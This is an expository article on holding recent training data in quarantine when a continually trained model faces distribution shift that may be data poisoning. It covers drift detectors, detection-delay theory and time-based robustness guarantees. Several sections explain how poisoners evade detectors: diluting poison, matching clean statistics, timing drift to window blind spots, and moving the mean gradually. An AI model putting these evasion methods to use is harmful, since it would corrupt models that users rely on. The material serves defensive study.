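# Quarantining recent training data when a continually trained model meets a distribution shift

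## How a quarantine for training data works

A quarantine for training data holds new data outside the training set until a release rule or a reviewer admits or discards them. It applies to machine-learning models that keep learning after deployment, where a bad week of data can damage a model that people already rely on. The drawback is that the model cannot learn from new data until they are released.

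A continually trained model keeps updating its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on data that arrive after deployment. How often it updates varies widely. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes incremental training, which updates the model on each new example, from periodic retraining, which collects examples in a buffer and trains on them after a set number of queries or when performance drops too far. Real designs mix the two. *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) describes a shopping recommender that retrains its main network at the end of each week and also adjusts a small network for each user after every five interactions. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising model that the Chinese video company Kuaishou trains continually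 in small batches on feedback from a service with more than 400 million daily users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect data for the next training step.

Operators keep updating their models because the data those models face change over time. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a trace from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and found that recommendation accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after one. Performance lost because the training data are older than the data a model now faces is called staleness. Factories have a related problem when they add new products to a line that still makes old ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning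 on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, and found that it cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% against the baselines. Those baselines included other ways of updating a model, so the figure is more a comparison of updating methods than a measure of whether updating helps.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe another motive, Cursor's, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users are harder to simulate than computers, so the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

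### Why an attack can look like an honest change

A distribution shift, which many researchers call "concept drift", is a change over time in the process that generates the data. The moment it happens is the change-point. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) treats a data stream as a series of draws from a probability distribution over inputs and labels. It distinguishes real drift, which changes the right answer for some inputs, from virtual drift, which changes only the mix of inputs. A spam filter faces virtual drift when a larger share of the mail is in Spanish, and real drift when a phrase that used to mark spam becomes common in ordinary mail.

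Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. In clean-label poisoning, every example is labeled correctly, so checking the labels does not reveal the poisoning.

A monitor that compares distributions can detect that the data has changed, but not why. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, reviewed the drift detectors then in use and concluded that none could tell real drift from malicious drift, because all of them measured how far two sets of data differ without analysing the content of the new data. Poisoned data can also look ordinary. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who had no access to the model and could poison only one task's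 data. Standard image corruptions, of a kind a failing camera might also produce, were enough to worsen the model's performance on both past and new tasks.

The same difficulty also arises in theory. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) prove that if an attacker shifts the distribution in a constant fraction of all tasks, then for some problems no method in a broad class, those that limit how far each update moves the model, can guarantee that the model converges. They attribute this to malicious changes becoming statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The best argument for including a human reviewer is that the reviewer can call the data supplier or look up who owns an account, and so get information that is not in the training data, a case the theorem does not cover.

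Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies (NSA, 2025) offers operators a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is a reasonable way to order a review queue, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a change is an attack, because innocent changes can be abrupt and attackers can work slowly. Among the innocent causes the guidance lists are a data field that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that alters who opens which files, and both can happen overnight.

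Harmless and hostile shifts are sometimes easy to tell apart, though. *USAD* (2026) reports a test on small photographs in which the harmless shift was a newer collection of similar pictures and the hostile one consisted of deliberately perturbed images. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless batches, two statistics caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the hostile batches. However, the harmless shift was mild, and the hostile images targeted a finished classifier rather than its training data, so the result does not show that poison is usually easy to distinguish from a harmless shift.

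### The loop, step by step

The loop begins when the operator picks a reference window, past data that the detector treats as normal, and tests each new portion of the stream against it. Cheng and colleagues compared a subset of data known to be safe with a subset of unknown quality. They also showed that a standard test can miss a large difference when someone chooses the data to evade it. They compared a million draws from a bell curve centred on zero with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The Mann–Whitney test, which looks at how two samples rank against each other, returned a p-value of 0.99, so it detected no difference. To address this, they passed both samples through a secret random function before testing.

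If the difference is large enough, the detector raises an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when the distribution has not changed. The detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a change-point and the alarm. The mathematics of detection is largely about the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay.

After the alarm, new data go into the holding area instead of the training set. Ordinary drift detectors can also trigger a buffer for new data, but the model is then trained on it. Korycki and Krawczyk describe the usual arrangement, in which a warning signal starts a buffer of recent examples, a new classifier trains on that buffer in the background, and a stronger signal replaces the old classifier with the new one. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that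 likewise responds to an alarm by removing outdated examples from the model's memory and refilling it with fresh ones. Adapting to the fresh examples is the right response to a real change, but about the worst one available if those examples are poisoned.

Diverting new data does not remove the data that entered the training set during the detection delay, so the operator also pulls back recent data already in the set. How much this matters depends on the learner. Many continual learners keep a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that they rehearse to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such a buffer is trusted at every future update, so one corrupted example in it does damage repeatedly.

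The harm may also show up late. In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) altered four pixels in the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, without changing the labels. They note that a sensor fault could cause such a shift as easily as an attacker could. Right after training on these images, the model still recognised 92.85% of clean 3s, compared with 99.54% for a model trained on unaltered images. After both models had learned the remaining digits, the figures were 51.90% and 89.33%. An operator who tested the model only right after the bad batch would have seen little wrong.

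It can be hard to tell how far back a quarantine should go. Hu and Duan describe an "attribution dilemma" in which a sudden jump in the model's parameters may come from a bad batch corrupting a healthy model, or from a good batch correcting a model that earlier batches had already corrupted. In the second case, discarding only the latest batch would remove the data that was correcting the model. If the model has already trained on the suspect data, removing the data from storage does not undo their effect, so the model must be rolled back to an earlier saved version.

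Meanwhile, the last trusted model keeps serving users. Operators already do this during routine retraining. For example, the shopping recommender described above keeps using its old networks during the hour and a half that each weekly retraining takes.

Reviewers then examine the held items and release each one unchanged, release it with a corrected label, or discard it. The review budget, the number of held items they can examine in a given period, is usually the scarcest resource in the loop.

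Discarding data can distort what a model learns, as Cursor found when training Composer, whose outputs affect the data it next trains on. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Because a discarded example could never count against the model, training favoured broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. They fixed this by keeping the examples and marking them as failures. A quarantine that discards data by category risks the same distortion wherever the model helps to produce its own training data.

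### What the operator has to decide

The first decision is what unit of data to hold. Holding single examples wastes the least clean data, but Korycki and Krawczyk warn that poisoned examples which form a coherent cluster get past outlier filters. That favours holding whole batches, although this also holds back the clean data inside them. Online services can also hold data by account. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) deals with hijacked accounts that the provider's own checks flag only after a lag. It leaves a gap between the period of behaviour used to train the model and the period that supplies the labels, so that the model does not learn from accounts already under an attacker's control.

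A quarantine can hold data because they look suspicious or simply because they are new. An early proposal, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), was to cache all training data, for example for 24 hours, and train only once there was enough to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate with confidence. *CitySpec with Shield* (2023) describes a smaller example, an assistant that turns written requirements for cities into formal ones. It keeps a user's new terms in temporary memory for the session and learns them permanently only after a filter for malicious input and a validation check. Holding all new data has the advantage of not depending on an alarm, but it keeps the model out of date even when nothing is wrong. Treating every unfamiliar distribution as hostile is worse, because a model that does so can never adapt.

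Software can do the review, as in CitySpec, and so can staff or outside experts. The NSA guidance recommends that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits long enough to review them before releasing a snapshot of their content, but it also notes that subtle edits can look valid to a human reader and still affect a model.

Finally, a quarantine needs a default action for data that nobody has reviewed by the end of the hold time, the period between the data's arrival and their release into training. Automatic release keeps the model current but benefits an attacker who can outlast or overwhelm the reviewers. Automatic discard keeps out poisoned data, but after a real change it may also remove exactly the data the model needs. Extending the hold only postpones the decision and lengthens the queue. For some models, the data also become outdated during the hold. Jackson and colleagues want feedback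 on the version of Composer they are currently training, and with one release every five hours, a one-day hold would outlast four versions.

### Four cases and a base rate

A suspect batch is part of either a real change or an attack, and the operator can make one of two decisions about it, so there are four cases.

| | Hold the data | Train on the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Real change** | Error: the model goes stale, and reviewers spend time on good data | Correct: the model adapts |
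| **Attack** | Correct: the poison stays out, though clean data in the same batch wait too | Error: the model learns the poison, and later updates may spread the damage |

The model becomes more stale the longer data are held, but this mostly ends when the data are released, whereas poison can stay in the model until someone finds it. A genuine drift and an attack can also happen together. Korycki and Krawczyk consider an attacker who injects contrary examples during a genuine drift, so that the learner faces two opposite changes at once and adapts slowly or not at all.

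How often each case arises depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1,000 batches arrive, an attacker has tampered with 1% of them, and nothing else has changed. Suppose also that the detector flags 95% of tampered batches and 5% of clean ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 tampered batches and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. The operator therefore holds about 59 batches, and only about 16% of them have been tampered with.

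Catching every attack would only slightly raise the share of quarantined batches that have been tampered with, to about 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 49%. Even at 5%, the quarantine protects training, because only about 0.05% of the 941 or so batches that go straight into training have been tampered with, compared with 1% of all incoming batches. But the false alarms make review less effective. If staff could review only 20 of the 59 quarantined batches and picked them at random, they would find about three of the attacks.

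Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to computer networks, assuming that 20 in a million daily log records came from intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem. Acting on every alarm is too costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

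If anything, the example understates the false alarms a continual learner would face, because it leaves out harmless shifts in the data. These cause long runs of alarms rather than scattered ones. If the stream changed permanently halfway through and the detector reacted as strongly as it does to an attack, nearly all of the remaining 500 batches would be quarantined, and so would later batches until someone updated the reference window.

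### Alternatives to holding

An operator can instead train on new data immediately and roll back when something looks wrong, as Hu and Duan do with an algorithm that discards the last two updates after an anomaly. Operators who expect some poisoned data to get in can try to make it harmless by limiting how far any one example can move the model, which Cheng and colleagues class as "robustification". Voting among several models, which the NSA guidance recommends, works as long as the poisoned data has reached only a minority of them.

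## Theory: how soon a change can be detected

A quarantine triggered by an alarm starts late, and the longer the detection delay, the more poisoned data the operator will later have to remove. Statisticians have studied this delay since the 1950s, at first for quality control in factories, and for simple cases they know the shortest delay any detector can achieve.

### The CUSUM detector

The standard detector is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires the operator to know the distribution f0 that generates the data before the change and the distribution f1 that generates them afterwards. For each new observation x, it computes the log-likelihood ratio L = ln(f1(x)/f0(x)), which is positive when x is more probable under f1 and negative when x is more probable under f0.

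A single observation is usually weak evidence. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares each ratio with a threshold on its own and ignores earlier data, which costs it most when the change is small, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Page added the ratios up instead. L is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, so the running sum drifts down and then turns upward. But a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and the evidence of a change would first have to make up that deficit. CUSUM avoids this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

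W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + L(n)), starting from W(0) = 0.

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean moves from 0 to 1. Then L is x − 0.5. If the observations are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, W takes the values 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at the fifth observation. W was last zero after the second observation, so the best estimate is that the new distribution began with the third.

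### What fewer false alarms cost

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. The usual measure of false alarms is γ, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing ever changes. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed measuring the delay by its average under the least favourable change-point and the least favourable data before the change.

The delay also depends on how different the two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, is the average of L when the data come from f1, so it measures how much evidence each observation adds after the change. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately

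delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

After the change, W rises by about D per observation, so it reaches the threshold b after about b/D observations. Before the change, W can reach b only through a run of chance results, and the average wait for such a run grows exponentially with b, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains. An operator who wants γ observations between false alarms therefore needs a threshold of about ln(γ), which gives the formula's delay of about ln(γ)/D. Lorden proved that no detector can beat this delay in the limit of rare false alarms and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every false-alarm level.

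Because of the logarithm, going from one false alarm per 10,000 observations to one per 100 million only doubles the delay. Small changes are slow to detect because D shrinks with the square of the shift. For a bell curve whose mean moves by θ standard deviations, D is θ²/2.

The formula is a first approximation, and a poor one for small shifts. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates CUSUM's delays numerically. The table compares these delays with the formula's for an average of 10,000 observations between false alarms.

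| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Delay by the formula | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | about 184,000 | 5,637 |

In the last row, the formula gives a delay of 184,000 observations, which cannot be right because the detector goes off by chance every 10,000. The calculated delay of 5,637 is not much use either, since it is only a little shorter than the 10,000 observations after which an alarm would have come anyway.

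These delays are averages, and single runs vary widely. Xie and colleagues plot one stream in which the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift after only 60 observations. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

### Poison mixed in at a small fraction

An attacker rarely controls the whole stream. Suppose that from the change-point on, a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and the rest are as before. The detector then has to distinguish the old distribution from a mixture that is almost identical to it. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives the relevant approximation, which is that for small ε the divergence of such a mixture is about ε²χ²/2. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how unlike clean data the poison is. Substituting this into the delay formula gives

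delay ≈ 2 ln(γ) / (ε²χ²),

poisoned examples admitted before the alarm ≈ ε × delay = 2 ln(γ) / (εχ²).

So the delay grows as 1/ε², and the amount of poison admitted grows as 1/ε. As long as the formula holds, an attacker who dilutes the poison tenfold makes the alarm take a hundred times as long and gets ten times as much poison into training.

To see where it stops holding, suppose half of all clean examples come from mobile phones and every poisoned example does. In this case χ² is exactly 1, and a poisoned share of 10% is as hard to detect as a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a bell curve. For small divergences there is a more accurate pair of approximations, γ ≈ (exp(b) − b − 1)/D and delay ≈ (b − 1 + exp(−b))/D, which reproduces the last two calculated delays in the table above. Applied to the mobile-phone example, it gives these figures:

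| Poisoned share | Delay if γ = 10,000 | Poisoned examples admitted | Delay if γ = 1 million | Poisoned examples admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 605 | 61 | 1,504 | 150 |
| 1% | 5,637 | 56 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.1% | 9,370 | 9 | 564,000 | 564 |

With a million observations between false alarms, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 1% gets four times as much poison in before the alarm, rather than ten times. Cutting the share again, to 0.1%, gains nothing, because the alarm then sounds about as often as it would by chance. But this limits the attacker only if reviewers who respond to the alarm find the poison, and at that share only one example in a thousand is poisoned. If they miss it and release the data, the attacker can continue.

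The calculation also assumes that the operator knows what the poison looks like, but in practice the attacker chooses it. Poison that matches clean data on everything the detector measures has a χ² divergence of zero, and adding more of it does not shorten the time to an alarm. If the poison contains something that clean data never contain, the divergence is infinite, and the first poisoned example is enough to raise the alarm, however small the poisoned share. The 1/ε² rule applies to poison between these extremes.

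The delay also determines how far back the quarantine has to reach, because it must extend to the change-point or the best available estimate of it. In the case with 1% poison and 10,000 observations between false alarms, an operator who quarantines only the latest 1,000 examples removes about 10 of the 56 poisoned ones and leaves the other 46 in the training set.

CUSUM estimates the time of the change without extra computation, as the moment after W was last at zero, but this estimate can be too early or too late. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, show how to put a margin of error on the time of the change after any detector raises an alarm. They test whether the change could have happened at each past moment and keep every moment that the test does not rule out. The cautious choice is to quarantine all data since the earliest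 remaining moment. The guarantee that the remaining moments include the real change, with a chosen probability, applies only when the alarm is genuine. Saha and Ramdas prove that no set of past moments can have an unconditional guarantee if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, since the real change may not have happened yet. The simplest form of the method also requires knowing the distribution before the change.

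### Detectors for unknown distributions

Operators of a continual learner seldom know f0 exactly and almost never know f1, so a common solution is to monitor the model's errors instead of its data. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced by João Gama and colleagues in 2004, tracks the error rate and records its lowest level. It gives a warning when the rate is about two standard deviations above that level and declares a drift at about three. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values, such as errors, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at every possible split. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

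Detectors that track errors need correct labels soon after each prediction, and labels are expensive. Detectors that monitor only the inputs don't need labels, but they react to any change, even one that doesn't harm the model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, warn that the resulting false alarms waste labelling effort and make users lose trust in the detector.

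Many input monitors use a two-sample test to check whether recent data and the reference window could have come from the same distribution. The test's stated false-alarm rate applies only to a single run. An operator who runs an independent test at the 5% level every day has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. A monitor's successive tests share much of their data, so a simple correction for the number of tests is too strict and delays detection.

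#### Betting against the old distribution

Conformal test martingales solve the problem of repeated testing. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a model needs retraining. The method gives each new example a score, for instance the true label minus the model's prediction, and ranks that score among all the scores so far. If the distribution of the data has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The method starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the ranks. A bet on high ranks, for example, multiplies the capital by a little more than 1 when the rank is high and by a little less when it is low. As long as the ranks are random, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on and whatever the distribution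 of the data.

How quickly the method detects a change depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines. With the signed prediction error as the score, the median delay ranged from 55 wines for a neural network to 156 for a support vector regression. With only the size of the error as the score, the support vector model's median delay rose to 720 wines, and in at least a quarter of the runs it raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. A score that ignored the labels and measured only the distance to the nearest training example needed 29 wines, but it would also react to a harmless change in the mix of inputs.

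The bettor also loses money while the distribution stays the same. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the median capital after a million observations without a change was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and the bettor has to win all of that back before the detector can raise an alarm. They therefore also ran a conformal version of CUSUM, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. This version has a weaker guarantee, because it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

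For years nobody knew how close these methods came to the shortest possible delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the older methods can take far longer. In one of their examples, the basic method's delay is at least about 9% of the period before the change, so a change after a million observations would go undetected for at least about 90,000 more. Even the conformal CUSUM can have delays that grow with the square root of γ instead of its logarithm. The paper's new method starts a new bet at every time step, spreads each bet over several strategies, and learns its scores from the data. Its delay approaches ln(γ)/D, the limit Lorden proved for known distributions, even when both distributions are unknown. The proof assumes independent observations and a long stretch of clean data before the change,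 so the result is much less useful for a continual learner with a short clean history.

#### Ignoring changes that do no harm

Many shifts call for no response. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that raises an alarm only when the model's error rises by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. The test computes an upper bound on the model's error on its original data and, as labels arrive, a lower bound on its error in use. The alarm goes off if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The bounds all hold at once, however many labels have arrived, so the operator can check after every label without adding false alarms. The test also works when labels arrive late or for only some examples.

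Two later papers reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to control false alarms without any labels from production. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of true labels with predicted ones.

When the data may keep drifting, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose a model has made 10,000 predictions with 5% errors, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the error rate jumps to 20%. The average passes 10% only after another 5,000 predictions, even if the operator knows every error exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at each time step, which avoids this problem but means running many tests at once.

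The test has a more basic weakness when used for a quarantine, because it measures the current model's error on the new data, while poison does its harm through what the next model learns from them. A clean-label poisoned example that the current model classifies correctly adds no error. A harmful-shift test is therefore good for deciding whether a model needs fresh data, but a bad choice as the only check on whether those data are safe.

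### Changes that a window scheme misses

Some changes go undetected however much data a detector has. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) study detectors that compare the average distribution in two windows and work out exactly which changes each window arrangement misses. Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss any pattern that repeats with the length of the window, because every window then contains one full cycle. A fixed reference window misses the same kind of repetition if the average over a cycle equals the average in the reference. A growing reference window can miss changes during the initial period if the stream then settles at that period's average.

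The experiments matched the theory in all but one case. In streams of 1,000 samples with a drift that repeated in step with the 100-sample windows, the sliding-window detector's lowest p-value was at least 0.27 in 90% of runs, too high to justify an alarm at any point. A detector with a fixed reference of 100 samples also failed to detect the drift, but one with a fixed reference of 150 samples detected it almost every time.

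The result gives an attacker only limited freedom, because a new kind of poison arriving in a previously clean stream changes the window's average, and a comparison against clean data will detect the change with enough data. To stay hidden, the attacker has to offset the poison with other data that restores the average. But a continual learner may update several times within one window and so train on the poison before the offsetting data arrives. The window should therefore be no longer than the interval between updates, or a second detector should cover that shorter interval.

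Running several detectors with different windows generally helps, since a change goes undetected only if it falls into the blind spot of every detector. Hinder and colleagues also show that detectors that look for a change inside a single window do not have this weakness. The blind spot can also be useful. In a water network where demand follows a weekly cycle, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to a leak.

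### The reference-window dilemma

Every detector for unknown distributions needs a reference sample of normal data, and a quarantine makes that sample hard to keep up to date. Adding new data to the sample means a slow change can redefine what counts as normal, but if the operator leaves quarantined data out, the alarm stays on after any real and lasting change.

A detector that compares each window of 1,000 observations only with the one before can miss a gradual change. Suppose it raises an alarm when the two means differ by three standard errors. If an attacker moves the mean by 0.02 standard deviations per window, the chance of an alarm at each comparison rises only from about 0.3% to 0.6%. After 50 windows the mean has moved by one standard deviation. Comparing the latest window with the original would show a difference of more than 20 standard errors, but this detector doesn't make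 that comparison. Gradual poisoning of network monitors exploits the same weakness.

A detector can also stop responding to a sudden change if nobody acts on it, so an operator who misses the first alarm may not get another. In one of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the betting capital stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, because by then red wines made up so much of the ranking that they no longer stood out. More generally, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that when the stream runs on long after a change, the old data become a negligible share of the total and the statistic adapts to the new data.

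A fixed reference window avoids this but gives the operator no way to tell when a lasting change has become acceptable. The most workable compromise is probably to keep two references. The first is a fixed window of data that someone has checked, which exposes slow changes. The second moves forward but adds only data that reviewers have released, so a reviewer's decision resets the alarm, not the passage of time. The same dilemma then arises in allocating review effort, because a reviewer who approves fifty small steps one at a time has approved the whole shift.

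Once reviewers accept a change as real, they still have to choose which data to retrain on. Vovk and colleagues suggest running the detector backwards from the most recent data until it reports a change. The data more recent than that point belong to the current distribution.

### When some of the data are already bad

The discussion so far has assumed that the data before the change are clean. In an open system, some data are likely to be bad at any time, and an attacker can use them to interfere with the detector. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) studies a stream in which an attacker can choose any values for up to a fraction ε of the data at each moment, while the mean of the clean data may change. Contamination can then hide a real change-point, shift its apparent date, or create a false one.

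They demonstrate this on daily air-pollution readings from Beijing. An existing robust method found two change-points in the original data, but after the researchers contaminated some of the readings to plant a fake one, it found only the fake. Their own method found the original two in both versions of the data.

Li and Yu also prove that if all one knows about the clean data is that their standard deviation is at most σ, no method can reliably locate changes smaller than about σ√ε, no matter how long the record is. With 1% contamination, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation, up to a constant factor. Below a certain level, though, contamination makes the problem no harder than ordinary noise already does. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) argues that Li and Yu's method can hide a change-point because it first splits the data to estimate averages robustly. It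 proposes an alternative that also works when observations depend on each other.

Li and Yu analysed complete records after the fact. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, deal with live streams, which is the case that matters for a quarantine. They find four regimes, depending on the size of the change:

- Very small changes are undetectable by any method. If extreme values are as rare in the clean data as in a bell curve, the limit is roughly ε multiplied by a logarithmic factor, or about 0.02 standard deviations at 1% contamination. If only the variance is bounded, it is again about √ε.
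- For moderate changes, the delay shrinks with the square of the change, just as it does without contamination.
- For larger changes, the delay falls more slowly as the change grows, at a rate that depends on how common extreme values are in the clean data.
- For very large changes, it stops falling altogether. A few wild values could all be contamination, so the detector has to wait for more of them than an attacker with a share of ε could plausibly produce.

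These results need careful interpretation when the operator wants to detect the contamination itself. A robust detector looks for changes in the clean data and is designed to ignore a contaminated fraction of up to ε, so it is working correctly if it raises no alarm when the poisoned share is below ε. A sensitive detector would flag the poison sooner, but an attacker could also trigger it at will and so keep good data out of training. An operator worried about both attacks would need both detectors, using the sensitive one to choose which data to hold and the robust one to help judge whether the underlying data have changed.

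### Why the cause stays open

These methods can detect a change, but they still cannot identify its cause. If a product launch and a bot campaign changed the data in the same way, every likelihood ratio, rank and error bound would be the same. A faster detector would raise the alarm sooner but would not show which of the two had caused it.

Sethi and Kantardzic write that drift caused by an attacker differs from other drift in that it affects only the malicious examples and depends on the deployed model, which the attacker probes first. They discuss attackers who evade a finished classifier, but someone preparing to poison a model may also probe it. An operator can look for such probing in the model's query logs, which a detector that monitors the training data does not cover.

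## Theory: what a delay protects against and what it costs

Holding data after an alarm gives people time to find out what triggered the alarm. How much protection this provides depends on when the attack began and how quickly people discover it. The harm from waiting depends largely on how fast the data are changing.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

Most research on data poisoning measures an attack by the number of examples the attacker alters. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that this number hardly limits someone who can keep posting online or pose as many users. They measure attacks in time instead. Every example has a birth date, the date on which it became available for collection. If t is the birth date of a poisoned example and t_end is the end of data collection, then

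earliness = t_end − (earliest t) + 1,

duration = (latest t) − (earliest t) + 1.

Suppose an attacker poisons data from March to May and the operator collects data until the end of August. The attack has a duration of three months and an earliness of six. During those three months, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples.

In this threat model, attackers cannot set birth dates directly. They can choose when to post, and they can give genuine data a later date by blocking someone else's upload and posting it themselves later. But no poisoned example can have a date from before the attack began.

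How safe this assumption is depends on where the dates come from. Wang and Feizi suggest taking them from a company's own records of when users created their data, the upload dates on other websites, or the time the collector first saw an example. The last is the safest for web data, because the owner of a page can often change its content without changing the date.

### What a hold blocks

If an operator leaves the latest h periods of data out of training, an attack with an earliness of h or less has no effect on the model, however many examples it contains, because all of its data fall in the excluded periods. With a 30-day hold, an attack that started 30 days ago has not yet affected the model, while one that started 31 days ago has one day of poisoned data in the training set.

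Once the first poisoned data leaves the hold, more enters training every day unless someone discovered the attack during the hold. A hold with no way to detect attacks therefore only postpones the damage. That is enough against an attacker with a deadline, such as one who wants to influence a model's answers before an election, but not against one who can wait.

A hold also gives detectors more data, as Wang and Feizi note. By the time the first poisoned example is due for release, the operator has h periods of the attack to examine. If the hold is longer than the detection delay, the detector raises the alarm while all the poisoned data is still in quarantine.

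### Letting models from different periods vote

An operator can limit the influence of recent data instead of excluding them. In Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation, the operator trains one new model per period on data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote on each prediction. This adds little training compute because the older models already exist.

If an attack began τ periods ago, only the τ newest models can have trained on its data. The worst it can do is make all of them vote for the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if, among the k − τ older models,

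votes for the winner ≥ votes for the runner-up + τ,

with one extra vote needed if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. The condition has to hold against every rival answer.

Suppose nine models, each trained on a different month of headlines, vote on how to class a new headline. Seven models, including the three newest, vote for politics, and two vote for world news. If an attack began two months ago, the attacker could control the votes of the two newest models. The other seven split five to two, so politics would still win by at least five to four. If the attack began three months ago, the attacker could control three votes. The other six split four to two, so world news could win five to four. The prediction is therefore safe against an earliness of up to two months.

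*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calls this kind of result "certified robustness", meaning a proof that no poisoning strategy can do more than a stated amount of harm. Here the operator can compute the guarantee for each prediction from the votes alone, even if the training data already contains poison.

A second theorem covers attacks of limited duration, including ones that ended long ago. Each model trains on n periods of data, so an attack lasting τ periods can reach τ + n − 1 models. A one-month attack can reach only one model if each trains on a single month of data, but 12 models if each trains on a year of data.

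Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, sorted into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates, testing models on each of the last 35 months using only earlier months for training. The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, classified 54.09% of headlines correctly. With 24 monthly models voting, accuracy was slightly lower, but a sizable share of test headlines had a guarantee against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

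However, a guarantee that no two-month attack can change a prediction also means that two months of real news can't change it. Suppose all 24 models agree on an answer and the right answer then changes permanently. Even if every new model learns the new answer immediately, the vote will take about a year to switch. Voting is therefore a poor choice where facts change suddenly, unless the operator can override it for changes that people have checked.

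The same test suggests how much this matters for different subjects. Wang and Feizi varied how many months of data a single model trained on:

| Category | Latest month only | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
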